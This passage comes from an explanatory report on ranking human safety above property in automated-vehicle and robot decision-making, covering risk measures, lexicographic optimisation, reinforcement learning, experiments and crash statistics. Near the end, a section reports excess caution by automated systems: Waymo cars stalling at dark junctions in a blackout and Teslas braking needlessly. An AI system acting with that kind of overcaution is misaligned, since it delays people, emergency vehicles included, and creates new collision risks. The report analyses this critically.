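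The result depends on an invented figure, the 0.9% chance that someone responds to gentle slowing. If that chance were below about one in 3,500, slowing gently would have a lower expected score than keeping speed. A planner that modelled pedestrians as behaving the same whatever the car did would miss this effect and choose gentle slowing over keeping speed.

The car also has three lower-ranked rules. Staying in the lane comes directly below avoiding pedestrians, and moving sideways breaks it with a score of 1. Helping the flow of traffic and keeping passengers comfortable come below that and are not ranked against each other. Slowing gently scores 1.77 on traffic flow and zero on comfort, while braking hard scores 15 and 12.25. Keeping speed breaks none of the three.

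### How the risk measure picks the winner

The expected value is only one way to measure the risk of a collision. Wongpiromsarn compares it with three others:

- **Worst case** is the highest possible score, however unlikely.
- **A quantile**, which financial analysts call value at risk, is the score that the result stays at or below with a chosen probability. At 99%, it ignores how bad the worst 1% of cases are.
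- **A tail average**, or conditional value at risk, is the average score in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%.

These measures give very different pictures of the same four manoeuvres:

| Risk measure | Keep speed | Slow gently | Brake hard | Move sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.225 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case | 225 | 175 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% quantile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99.95% quantile | 225 | 175 | 0 | 0 |
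| Average of the worst 1% | 22.5 | 175 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% | 225 | 175 | 0 | 0 |

Which of the first two manoeuvres ranks higher depends on the measure. In the worst 1% of cases, slowing gently always leads to a collision, whereas keeping speed does so only a tenth of the time. In the worst 0.1%, both always lead to a collision, but slowing gently ranks higher because the impact is slower.

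With the 99% quantile and a collision threshold of zero, all four manoeuvres satisfy the top rule. The car keeps its speed because doing so breaks no other rule. With the 99.95% quantile and the same threshold, only braking hard and moving sideways satisfy the top rule. The car then brakes hard if a one-metre departure from the lane counts as a violation, and moves sideways if the lane rule's threshold allows that departure.

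Slowing gently can also win if the designers use the worst case, set the collision threshold at 200, and count a one-metre lane departure as a violation. Keeping speed then fails the top rule. The other three options pass it, but moving sideways breaks the lane rule, and hard braking does worse than slowing gently on traffic flow and comfort. If the designers use the expected value instead, slowing gently never wins, because any threshold high enough to permit it also permits keeping speed.

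A worst-case threshold of 200 would be hard to defend because it would allow a vehicle to hit a pedestrian at 48 km/h, even if the collision were certain. On Monfort and Mueller's injury curve, an adult hit at that speed has about an even chance of serious injury or death. Judging actions by their worst case therefore doesn't make a vehicle cautious if the threshold is lax.

These results also depend on which dangers the designers include. Wongpiromsarn based the example on an incident in Romania, in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after crossing into the opposite lane to avoid someone who had fallen in its path. The example has no rule for collisions with other vehicles, so moving sideways appears to carry no risk of injury, although it might be the worst choice on a road with oncoming traffic.

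### What people still have to decide

Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory in the pedestrian example is best for everyone. The choice depends on the risk measure and on how much risk is acceptable, so it matters who sets them. The March paper suggests that a designer could start from a regulator's rulebook and add risk measures and thresholds to it. In the van example, even if the regulator ranked injury above property, the designer could still make the van brake by choosing a threshold of 3%. A regulator that wants its ranking to control what vehicles do must therefore also set or limit the thresholds.

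Chang and colleagues formalised 19 driving rules and note that they can be ordered in more than $10^{35}$ ways. To make the ranking manageable, they sort the rules into groups, such as safety, road compliance and comfort, and rank the groups. The safety group has one rule for collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, and another for collisions with vehicles. Both use kinetic energy as the score. Neither distinguishes an empty parked car from an occupied one, and no rule covers property as such. Someone who wanted to put injury before material loss would have to add that distinction.

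Small changes in how a rule is scored can also change which trajectories a rulebook prefers. Chang and colleagues originally required a vehicle's whole outline to be on the correct side of the road. When they required only its centre to be there and left the ranking of the rules the same, the rulebook's preference changed for 69 pairs of trajectories.

Data on human preferences can help with these choices only up to a point. In a set of 92 driving scenarios, the rulebook by Chang and colleagues matched people's overall preferences about 81% of the time. The typical individual agreed with those overall preferences only about 84% of the time, so no single ranking could satisfy everyone. Wongpiromsarn's September paper leaves learning rules, thresholds and priorities from data to future work. But a threshold learned from ordinary driving would reproduce the risks drivers already take, including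 risks pedestrians never agreed to.

Writing the choices down makes them easier to inspect. Wongpiromsarn argues in the Iowa State article that engineers, regulators and courts could check after a crash whether a robot had followed the priorities people had set for it. An investigator could establish, for example, that a van braked because both of its options were below a 3% injury threshold. The people who approved the threshold would still have to answer whether 3% was an acceptable risk to impose on the cyclist.

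## Computing decisions that respect the priority

Once designers have settled the ranking and any thresholds, the van's software has to find the best manoeuvre, often within a fraction of a second. This is easy with a short list of options, but harder when the options form a continuous range or when one decision affects the next.

### One objective at a time

The basic procedure deals with injury first and material cost afterwards:

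1. Estimate the injury risk and the material cost of every option.
2. Find the lowest injury risk.
3. Discard every option with a higher risk.
4. Choose the cheapest option that remains.

In symbols, let $S$ be the set of options, $R(x)$ the injury risk of option $x$ and $C(x)$ its cost. The procedure computes

$$S_1 = \{x \in S : R(x) = \min_{S} R\}, \qquad S_2 = \{x \in S_1 : C(x) = \min_{S_1} C\}$$

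and the van carries out any option in $S_2$. If the designers rank a further objective, such as delay, they add another round. Engineers call this sequential or preemptive optimisation.

Here is the procedure at work on the van example, with three more manoeuvres added:

| Option | Injury risk | Damage (euros) | Injury round | Cost round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 2% | 0 | Discard | |
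| Brake and steer onto the kerb | 1.2% | 500 | Discard | |
| Brake and scrape past a parked car | 0.5% | 1,000 | Discard | |
| Swerve into parked hatchbacks | 0.1% | 30,000 | Keep | Choose |
| Swerve into a parked sports car | 0.1% | 80,000 | Keep | Discard |

Scraping past a parked car would remove most of the injury risk for 1,000 euros. Hitting the hatchbacks would reduce the risk by another 0.4 percentage points for another 29,000 euros, or 7.25 million euros per injury avoided. The procedure never calculates this figure because it discards the scrape before comparing costs.

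### One very large weight

Most optimisation software minimises a single number, so engineers often replace the two rounds with a weighted sum, $W R(x) + C(x)$. The weight $W$ is an exchange rate. For a finite list of options, the sum picks the same option as strict priority if

$$W > \frac{\text{largest difference in cost}}{\text{smallest non-zero difference in injury risk}}$$

If the weight on risk is large enough, any difference in risk between two options outweighs any possible difference in cost, so cost decides only between equally safe options.

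In the table, the largest difference in cost is 80,000 euros and the smallest difference in risk is 0.004, so any weight above 20 million is enough to guarantee the right choice. With a weight of 5 million, the scrape scores 26,000 and the hatchbacks score 35,000, so the van would scrape past. The 20 million threshold holds only for the manoeuvres in the table. If the planner adds one with a risk of 0.1001%, the required weight rises to 80 billion.

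Weights that large cause rounding errors. The variant of the van example with a one-in-a-billion difference in risk needs a weight above 30 trillion, so a 0.1% risk adds 30 billion to the score. Many chips store numbers in 32 bits, with about seven significant digits. Near 30 billion, these numbers are about 2,000 apart, so a cost difference of 500 euros may be lost in rounding. Using more bits helps, but each further rank multiplies the top weight by another large factor. With five ranks, each weighted a million times as heavily as the next, the top weight is $10^{24}$ times the bottom one, while a standard 64-bit number holds only about 16 significant digits.

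Over a continuous range, two options can differ in injury risk by as little as you like, so no finite weight on risk is large enough to always put it ahead of material loss. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that no single score, whatever its formula, can represent this ranking. Suppose one could. For each level of injury risk, take one option that costs nothing and another that costs one euro. Their scores are the ends of an interval. The intervals for different levels of risk can't overlap, because both options at the lower risk must score higher than both options at the higher one. Every interval contains a fraction, so each level of risk would have its own fraction. But a continuous range has more points than there are fractions, so no such score exists.

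A computer can follow the ranking by storing injury and material loss as two numbers and comparing injury first, then material loss if injury is equal. But it can't use a standard optimiser that requires one smooth score.

### Weights that change during the search

Many planners improve a trajectory step by step, each time making the change that lowers its score fastest. This search can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes the trajectory worse even though a very different one would be better. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, in *Lexicographic Descent*, argue that sequential optimisation is prone to getting stuck because it settles the top rule before the lower rules can guide the search. A huge fixed weight on the top rule causes the same problem and also makes the solver numerically unstable.

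One method combines all the rules in a weighted sum and shrinks the weights of lower-priority rules as the search proceeds, until each weight is negligible compared with that of the rule above it. The sum eventually ranks any two trajectories in the correct order, but how long this takes depends on the pair, so no fixed set of weights ranks every pair correctly.

How quickly the top rule's relative weight grows strongly affects whether the search finds the best point. A test with two rules and 10,000 random starting points compared three schedules. When the weight grew by 10% at every step, the search reached the best point from only 2.5% of the starting points. Linear growth raised this to 73.5%, and much slower growth, with the fourth root of the number of steps, raised it to 100%. If the lower rule's relative weight shrinks too early, that rule can't pull the search out of a poor region.

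The search is proven only to approach points where small adjustments no longer noticeably improve the top rule, and such a point may not have the lowest injury risk. Sequential optimisation has the same guarantee.

Penlington and colleagues also compared the two methods in simulated traffic built from Waymo's recordings, with collision avoidance ranked first among five rules. The methods tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios, and in two of the 150 the sequential planner left the road and stopped. They then built 15 variants of a scenario in which a car cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam. Lexicographic Descent did better in 13 of them, while the sequential planner stayed behind the other car in all 15.

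That count makes the new method look better than it is. Across the 15 variants, its average violation of the collision rule was 0.0038, nearly 70 times the sequential planner's. The rule also covers keeping a safe distance, so a violation isn't necessarily a crash. But anyone who puts preventing injury strictly first should prefer the method with the lower average on that rule, even if it loses most of the individual comparisons.

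### Slack and circular preferences

Because estimated risks are almost never exactly equal, designers often allow some slack, meaning that an option may fall a little short of the best achievable safety in order to reduce cost. If the software compares options in pairs and ignores any difference in risk up to the slack, its preferences can go round in a circle, as in the earlier example with risks of 1%, 2% and 3%. Take a slack of 0.005 and three manoeuvres:

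| Manoeuvre | Injury risk | Damage (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 30,000 |
| B | 0.014 | 20,000 |
| C | 0.018 | 10,000 |

B beats A on cost and C beats B on cost, because the risks in each pair differ by only 0.004. But A beats C on safety, because their risks differ by 0.008.

Software that ranks manoeuvres in this circle may not report an error. Suppose it keeps the best manoeuvre so far and compares each new one with it. If it checks A, B and then C, it ends with C. The order C, B, A gives A, and the order A, C, B gives B. A planner that samples trajectories at random could therefore act differently in two identical emergencies.

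Measuring slack from the lowest achievable risk avoids the circle. The lowest risk here is 0.010, so the planner keeps every manoeuvre with a risk up to 0.015 and chooses B, the cheaper of the two that remain. The order in which it checks them doesn't affect the choice, but an option the van doesn't take still can. If the planner finds a manoeuvre D with a risk of 0.008 and damage of 40,000 euros, the limit falls to 0.013, which rules out B, and the van chooses A.

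A fixed threshold avoids both problems because it applies to each manoeuvre's own risk, as in Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks. With a limit of 0.015, A and B have no excess risk and C has an excess of 0.003, regardless of which other manoeuvres are on the list.

A fixed threshold can be too strict or too lax because designers must choose it without knowing what each situation allows. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, compare a request to arrive within 30 minutes with one to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest possible time. The 30-minute limit may be impossible to meet in heavy traffic and far too lax at night. Likewise, a risk limit of 0.015 would let the van take 150 times the necessary risk if a manoeuvre with a risk of 0.0001 were available.

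Either kind of allowance can also let the system accept a higher risk of injury to save very little money. If B cost only one cent less than A, the van would still choose B, in effect valuing an injury at 2.50 euros. Designers who want an allowance only to absorb errors in the estimates should therefore make it no larger than those errors.

### Decisions that follow one another

Each choice on a delivery round affects later ones. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, such as the van's position and speed, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state. Every step carries a reward or penalty, and a policy specifies which action to take in each state.

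To apply strict priority, the software can work backwards from the end of the trip. For each state, it finds the lowest achievable chance of injury from there on and removes every action that doesn't achieve it. It then looks for the policy that minimizes material loss using only the remaining actions. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) proves that, for a finite model in which later rewards count for less, some policy without random choices is optimal from every starting state. Designers can therefore give up the continuity axiom and still keep this convenient property of ordinary models.

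They also show that a single reward cannot express the goal if any chance of a disaster, however small, is worse than every safe result. The planner must then track both the chance that the trip stays safe and the expected reward if it does. They add that ranked objectives suit only problems where designers really refuse to trade one goal for another, and that such problems may be uncommon.

In one known environment, a large enough penalty can have the same effect as a ranking. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes work by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, who calculate penalties intended to make the optimal policy minimise the chance of reaching unsafe end states. The calculation uses properties of the environment, so a penalty that is large enough for one city may be too small for another.

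In 2015, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib added slack to ranked decision processes, which lets designers specify how much each objective may lose for the sake of the ones below it. The ranking can also depend on the state, so a van could rank clearing the lane higher when a fire engine is near. Tercan and Prabhu explain that the method is guaranteed to find the desired policy only with suitably chosen slacks, which are generally too tight to be useful. Larger slacks may still work in practice, but without the guarantee.

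Slack needs more care over a whole trip than in a single choice, because small losses add up. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove for a related method that a tolerance of $\tau$ per decision can cost the top objective up to

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

in total, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a tolerance of 0.005 per decision allows a total loss of up to 0.5. To keep the total within 0.005, the designers would have to cut the tolerance to 0.00005.

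### Learning by trial and error

A planner that lacks the probabilities can try actions and learn from the results, which researchers call reinforcement learning. In Q-learning, a common version, the software estimates how good each action is in each state. After every step, it updates the estimate using the reward it received and the value of the best action in the next state.

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári adapted Q-learning to ranked objectives in 1998. They capped each objective's value at a threshold so that lower-ranked objectives could decide between actions that reached it. A threshold for a whole trip is a problem because it depends on what has already happened.

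Suppose a company limits the injury risk of each van trip to 10 in a million. Depending on roadworks, the van has accumulated a risk of either 2 or 9 in a million when it reaches a junction, where a shortcut would add 5. It should take the shortcut in the first case, for a total of 7, but not in the second, for a total of 14. Thresholded Q-learning stores only one value for taking the shortcut at this junction, so it compares the 5 still to come with the limit of 10 and allows the shortcut both times. For this reason, it lacks the guarantees of ordinary Q-learning, and Tercan and Prabhu found that it can fail even on the common task of reaching a destination while also taking the route into account. They propose adjusting the policy directly to improve the most important unmet objective without making higher-priority ones worse.

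Skalse and colleagues dropped the fixed threshold and measured tolerance from the best value available. In each state, their algorithm keeps the actions within $\tau$ of the best on the top objective, then those within $\tau$ of the best remaining one on the next objective, and so on. With a tolerance of zero, it matches the 1998 algorithm. They prove that it converges to a policy that respects the ranking, provided that:

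- the numbers of states and actions are finite and the rewards are bounded;
- the software tries every action in every state infinitely often, with suitably shrinking updates;
- the tolerance is smaller than any real difference between the values of two actions.

Designers generally can't check the last condition in advance, because they would need the values the software is trying to learn. The second condition is a more serious problem for a van on a real street, because trying every action includes driving at people. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms end with a safe policy but do not guarantee safety during learning.

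One remedy is a separate safety layer. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes three forms that Krasowski and colleagues distinguish. The layer can replace an unsafe action with another, adjust it to a nearby safe one, or remove unsafe actions before the software chooses. Safety then takes priority from the start, while the policy is still learning. The protection depends on how well the layer's test identifies unsafe actions, and some versions of that test rely on learned models.

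Recent systems still rank learned values when they choose an action. The agent in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) first minimises the expected number of norm violations and considers reward last. This keeps the order easy to inspect, but noise remains a problem. Without a tolerance, small errors in the estimated number of violations can decide choices that should have depended on reward.

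### Capping the risk

Designers can also set a maximum risk $\delta$ and look for the cheapest policy that stays within it:

$$\min_{\pi} C(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi) \le \delta$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy. Researchers call this formulation a constrained Markov decision process. It guarantees that the average risk stays below the cap if the model is right, but it doesn't reward reducing the risk further.

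Under a cap on average risk, the cheapest policy may need to choose at random, which strict priority never requires. In the original van example with a cap of 1%, braking carries a risk of 2% and swerving a risk of 0.1%, so a van that obeyed the cap every time would swerve. But a van that brakes 47% of the time and swerves 53% of the time also has an average risk of 1%, and it cuts the expected damage from 30,000 euros to about 15,800. Nearly half the cyclists would then face twice the permitted risk.

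The best policy under a cap can also depend on where the trip began. A van that starts in a dangerous district uses up more of its allowance there, so it may have to drive more cautiously on a later street than a van that started somewhere quiet. Shakerinava and colleagues contrast this with ranked processes, where one policy is best from every starting point.

If every policy exceeds a cap, the problem has no solution, so designers with several ranked requirements need a way to give some of them up. Tercan and Prabhu suggest adding caps one at a time, starting with the most important, until no policy can satisfy them all. For driving, Xiao and colleagues instead start with every rule and relax the least important ones first until the car has a feasible course, keeping each relaxation as small as possible. Problems with caps can also be converted into ranked problems, and vice versa. *Solving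 Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) reports a result by Pineda and colleagues that turns a capped problem into a series of ranked ones with slack.

Some pairs of goals have an exact two-stage solution without a cap. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) shows how to maximise average reward while guaranteeing the best possible probability of staying safe. This gives safety strict priority over reward, but the method applies only to goals that are related in a particular way.

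In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid dangerous experiments by training a neural network only on stored data. They first train it to minimise safety violations, then retrain it to earn more reward, with a penalty that grows whenever violations exceed a set budget. In simulated robot and driving tasks, it had fewer violations and performed better than capped methods that also learned from stored data.

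They prove that expected violations stay within the budget plus an error term that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data, and keeping the error the same on a task twice as long takes about sixteen times as much. The bound assumes that the data cover the situations the new policy will get into. A van trained on recordings of cautious drivers may have few examples of what happens after a hard swerve.

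LexiSafe is less strict than its name suggests, because its second stage may use any policy within the safety budget, without preferring those that cause fewer violations. The proof about violations also covers only the network produced by the first stage. Yang and colleagues assume that the network keeps what it learned about safety when it is retrained for reward. The penalty encourages this, but they do not prove it.

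### A search with a certified margin

Wongpiromsarn's September 2026 paper addresses a different weakness: a planner usually can't determine how far its answer is from the best one. The paper's branch-and-bound method needs only a way to evaluate the risk of any manoeuvre and a limit on how quickly that risk can change.

Suppose the only choice is how far to steer sideways, and the risk can't change by more than one percentage point per metre. If steering 1.5 metres has a risk of 3%, then every distance between 1 and 2 metres has a risk of at least 2.5%. If the software has already found a manoeuvre with a risk of 2%, it can discard that whole range after a single test. It takes the widest range it can't yet rule out, splits it in half, tests the middle of each half and repeats.

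At any moment, the software has the lowest risk it has found and a lower limit on the risk of any manoeuvre in the remaining ranges. If these are 2% and 1.8%, its answer is at most 0.2 percentage points worse than the best, a difference called the certified gap. When time runs out for one rule, the software keeps every manoeuvre at least as safe as the best it has found and moves on to the next rule. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as allowing some slack from the best achievable value, except that the software can report how large the slack might be. Once it finds a manoeuvre within a rule's threshold, it stops trying to reduce that risk and only filters out manoeuvres that exceed the threshold.

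Wongpiromsarn tested the method on the simulated motorway merge. The ranking puts avoiding collisions first, then not forcing the car behind to brake hard and keeping a three-second gap, and comfort last. Eight numbers describe each possible path. The search was limited to 50 milliseconds, short enough to replan 20 times a second, and used about 370 risk evaluations.

| Rule | Excess risk of starting path | Excess risk of final path |
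|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 0 | 0 |
| Limit braking by the car behind (m/s²) | 0.28 | 0 |
| Keep a three-second gap | 0 | 0 |
| Comfort | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The software eliminated the excess braking in under a millisecond and found its final path within 22 milliseconds. Zero excess is the best possible result for the top three rules. But the starting path already met the collision threshold, so the test doesn't show how quickly the method can reduce an excessive collision risk, as the van would need to do when a cyclist falls.

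The 50 milliseconds also exclude the time needed to evaluate risk. Each evaluation of the top three rules requires 200 simulated merges, so one plan could require up to 74,000 simulated merges. Wongpiromsarn notes that engineers would usually replace the simulation with a fast neural network, and that the certificates don't yet account for such a network's errors or for chance variation in the simulated cases.

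The limit on how quickly risk can change is also uncertain. In the merging test, it was the steepest change found when comparing random pairs of paths, plus a safety margin. If risk rises more steeply somewhere between the sampled paths, the software could discard the safest manoeuvre and still report a small gap.

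## Evidence from people, robots, vehicles and language models

Gradually raising the repair bill in the van example would show whether human drivers follow strict priority, just as it would for the van's software. Most experiments on driving ethics test easier choices because they leave out both probabilities and money.

### Choices in a virtual car

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) had 105 people drive a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles emerged from fog, one in each lane, and the driver had to choose which to hit. Sometimes one lane was empty. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, single people and groups. Drivers had four seconds to choose in some trials and one second in others.

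The researchers then tested how well a single scale of value could predict these choices. In their model, each obstacle $i$ has a value $v_i$. Leaving aside small corrections for the lanes, the probability that a driver spares $i$ and hits $j$ is

$$P(\text{spare } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_i - v_j)}}$$

When people had four seconds to choose, the model's value was 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man, which gives a 65.5% chance of sparing the boy over the man. The researchers compared this model with two others, one with a separate number for every pair of obstacles and one with a single number for each category, such as animals.

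| What has its own number | Parameters | Correct predictions, four seconds | Correct predictions, one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair of obstacles | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Each obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Each category | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

When participants had four seconds to choose, the categories that best fitted the data were an empty lane, objects, animals, people, and groups of people or animals. An obstacle's category predicted their choices almost as well as its exact identity.

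The results fit two explanations equally well: drivers may weigh people and property on a single scale, or they may give people strict priority. Suppose one driver would destroy any number of traffic cones to spare a person, and another would destroy at most a thousand. Both would hit the cone if they had to choose between one cone and one person. To tell them apart, the experiment would have to make them choose between hitting a person and destroying a large amount of property, or between destroying property and taking a small chance of hitting a person.

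The values on the scale measure how consistently people chose, so they can't be read as exchange rates. If every driver always spared the person, the best-fitting gap between people and objects would grow without limit, whichever rule the drivers followed. The gap is finite because drivers made mistakes. When one lane was empty, they still hit the only obstacle in 2.8% of the slow trials and 12% of the fast ones. The range of values shrank by half when drivers had one second to choose, but that doesn't mean they valued people half as much.

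Most of the participants were university students or visitors to a philosophy conference. Sütfeld and colleagues excluded three people who chose the opposite of the model's prediction in more than half their trials, which probably made the model look slightly more accurate than it was. They suggest that a scale of value could settle a harder choice between almost certainly killing a dog and taking a 5% risk of injuring a person, but they did not give participants that choice.

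Researchers could probably test this more cheaply with an ordinary survey that varies the risks and repair bills. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual reality with written questions about traffic dilemmas and found only minor differences in people's choices.

### Expert views on overtaking a cyclist

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 12 academics and six industry experts about a much more common decision. An automated car taking its passenger to an important meeting catches up with a cyclist riding at half its speed. A double yellow line forbids overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty.

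Only one expert, who had a background in law, said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake, partly to save time and partly for safety. They thought a slow car could disrupt traffic and create new risks, and that a cyclist might find it stressful to have a car close behind.

If overtaking is safer, it is also the right choice under strict priority, so these answers don't show that the experts would trade risk for time. Two other comments are more informative. One expert said that prioritising zero risk could mean not moving at all, which is an objection to strict priority in everyday driving. Another called safety non-negotiable but warned against driving so passively that the car disrupts traffic. Someone who holds both views probably has in mind an acceptable-risk threshold or a very high exchange rate.

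The interviews can't show which, because the researchers didn't give the experts a probability of injury or ask how much delay would justify that risk. They also recruited participants through their own networks and referrals. Their main question about the video was what the road users would do next, so the experts who said what the car should do were volunteering an opinion.

Neither study gives a reason to prefer strict priority for human safety over weighing injury much more heavily than material loss. The virtual drivers ranked people above objects when the outcome was certain, and the experts put safety first without saying how small a risk of injury should still take priority.

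### Robots that rank their plans

Roboticists have built machines that follow strict rankings of principles. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues wrote decision software for an unmanned aircraft that might have only bad options left in an emergency (*Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*, 2016). They ranked its principles by seriousness, treating hitting people as worse than hitting airport equipment or damaging the aircraft. When every available plan broke some principle, the software chose the one with the least serious violations.

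The researchers checked the software with a model checker, a program that works through every state another program can reach. They proved that the aircraft always chooses the best available plan according to its ranking and its beliefs. If one of those beliefs is wrong, such as that a field is empty, the aircraft may land on someone and the proof still holds. The software also represents each belief as either true or false, so the ranking never includes a risk such as a 2% chance of injury.

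Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested a similar priority on small wheeled robots in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. One robot had to cross an arena with a virtual hole in it, while other robots stood in for people walking towards the hole. The first robot simulated the outcome of each possible action and scored the danger to itself and to the person. A safe outcome scored 0, a collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10.

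The robot chose the action that was least dangerous for the person, and protected itself only when every action left the person equally safe. This gives human safety strict priority over material loss, which here is damage to the robot. The rule also ranks one harm to a person against another, since the robot would bump into someone to stop them falling.

With one person in the arena, the robot kept them from falling into the hole every time. With two people heading for the hole, it often turned from one to the other, and in 14 of 33 trials both fell in. The robot repeated its predictions several times during each trial, and nothing in its program made it keep its previous choice.

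Strict priority makes this kind of dithering more likely, because small errors in the robot's estimates can repeatedly change which of two people in almost equal danger it puts first. One remedy is for the robot to keep its current plan unless another is better by some margin. This margin is a form of slack, and here it would protect people instead of saving money.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) combined the two lines of work in *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They put the ethical reasoning in a separate layer above the robot's normal controller. The layer simulates possible plans, applies ranked rules based on Asimov's laws, and can replace the robot's plan with a safer one. It keeps a log of its reasoning, so an investigator can find the rule behind a decision. The researchers formally verified the reasoning, but such a proof doesn't cover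 mistakes in the simulation.

### Simulated traffic and real crashes

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp ran a larger but less relevant test of the Munich planner, using about 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The planner's score combines several principles, including minimising total risk, giving priority to whoever is worst off and treating people equally. The test examined how these principles distribute risk among road users. Because the score leaves out property damage, the test could not show how much damage the planner would allow to avoid an injury.

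Road data cover both human injury and material loss. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by car insurers. The two sets of records are hard to compare because companies must report even trivial contacts involving automated cars to the federal government, while many small crashes between human drivers go unreported. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of the driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

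Only 22% of the crashes involving highly automated vehicles were definitely or possibly serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years, and they ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often.

The 68% figure covers injury and property damage together. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) gives Waymo's own injury figures, which cover more than 220 million miles. Compared with human drivers on the same roads, Waymo's cars were in 94% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, 93% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 84% fewer that injured cyclists.

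Serious injuries may have fallen more than crashes in general simply because the cars hit things more slowly, rather than because they put people before property. A car that always watches the road and brakes early has slower impacts. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, cutting the impact speed from 49 to 24 km/h reduces a pedestrian's risk of serious injury or death from 50% to 10%. The slower car would still dent whatever it hit, so serious injuries would fall more than crashes even if its software didn't distinguish people from objects. The figures for injuries and crashes also come from different methods and periods, which makes them hard to compare.

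Insurance claims allow a more direct comparison. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, counted liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles:

| Type of claim | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% |

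The reductions in property claims and injury claims are proportionally almost the same. Human drivers would have had one injury claim for every three property claims. At that ratio, Waymo would have had three injury claims alongside its nine property claims. It had two, and chance could easily explain the difference.

Even much more data would be weak evidence about the decision rule, because the same manoeuvre nearly always protects both people and property. Suppose an emergency like the van's, in which a car must choose between injury and damage, occurs once every million miles. Over 220 million miles, a fleet that always braked would injure about four more people than a fleet that always swerved. That difference would be very hard to separate from the effects of different routes, weather and reporting.

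Crash databases contain only what the car did, but the rule would show up in the car's records of the manoeuvres it considered and rejected. An investigator who knew the estimated injury risk and repair cost of each could check whether the car ever accepted a higher risk of injury to reduce the repair cost.

### The costs of excess caution

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went out across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated each dead signal as a four-way stop, and some sent the company's remote staff a request for confirmation before going on. According to Slotkin, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, so cars stood still at dark junctions with their hazard lights on while other drivers cut around them.

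Waymo later reported that its cars had got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that night without a crash or an injury. The harm was mostly lost time, which many people would accept for one night. The cars were following a rule to stop and request guidance in unclear situations, which is sensible for a single vehicle. The trouble came when many cars did this at once, because a blocked junction can delay fire engines as well as commuters.

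Needless braking is a more common form of excess caution. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of sudden braking with the driver-assistance system on. Needless braking can cause an injury because the driver behind may not stop in time.

Suppose hard braking injures someone in the car behind once in 20,000 times, and a particular kind of shadow turns out to be a person once in 100,000 times. In 100,000 such cases, braking hard would injure five people to save one. If the injuries were equally serious, strict priority would require the van to drive on. If the pedestrian would probably die and the people in the cars behind would only have sore necks, a ranking that puts deaths first would require it to brake. Putting injury first therefore doesn't always mean choosing the action that looks most cautious, and the right choice depends on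 good estimates of both risks.

There is little sign that braking has made Waymo's cars more dangerous to follow. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars. That is a much smaller improvement than the 91% fall in crashes where a Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead, but a car has far less control over the vehicle behind it. The average could still include some crashes that gentler braking would have prevented.

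Excess caution can also change how people behave. Sütfeld and colleagues point out that if a car drives too cautiously, its owner may switch the automation off, and other drivers may overtake it dangerously. A designer who counts only the car's own collisions would miss both effects.

Regulators can also be too cautious. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argues that people demand flawless machines while accepting about 115 deaths a day in American crashes with human drivers, and that this double standard delays cars that would save lives. If the safety figures hold as the cars become more common, a regulator who gave injury prevention strict priority should approve them quickly. The main doubt is whether results from the places Waymo has chosen would carry over to snowy roads, other companies' cars and towns with fewer detailed maps. A regulator can reasonably want evidence on that before a wider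 launch, but the delay leads to injuries as well as financial costs.

### Written constitutions for robots

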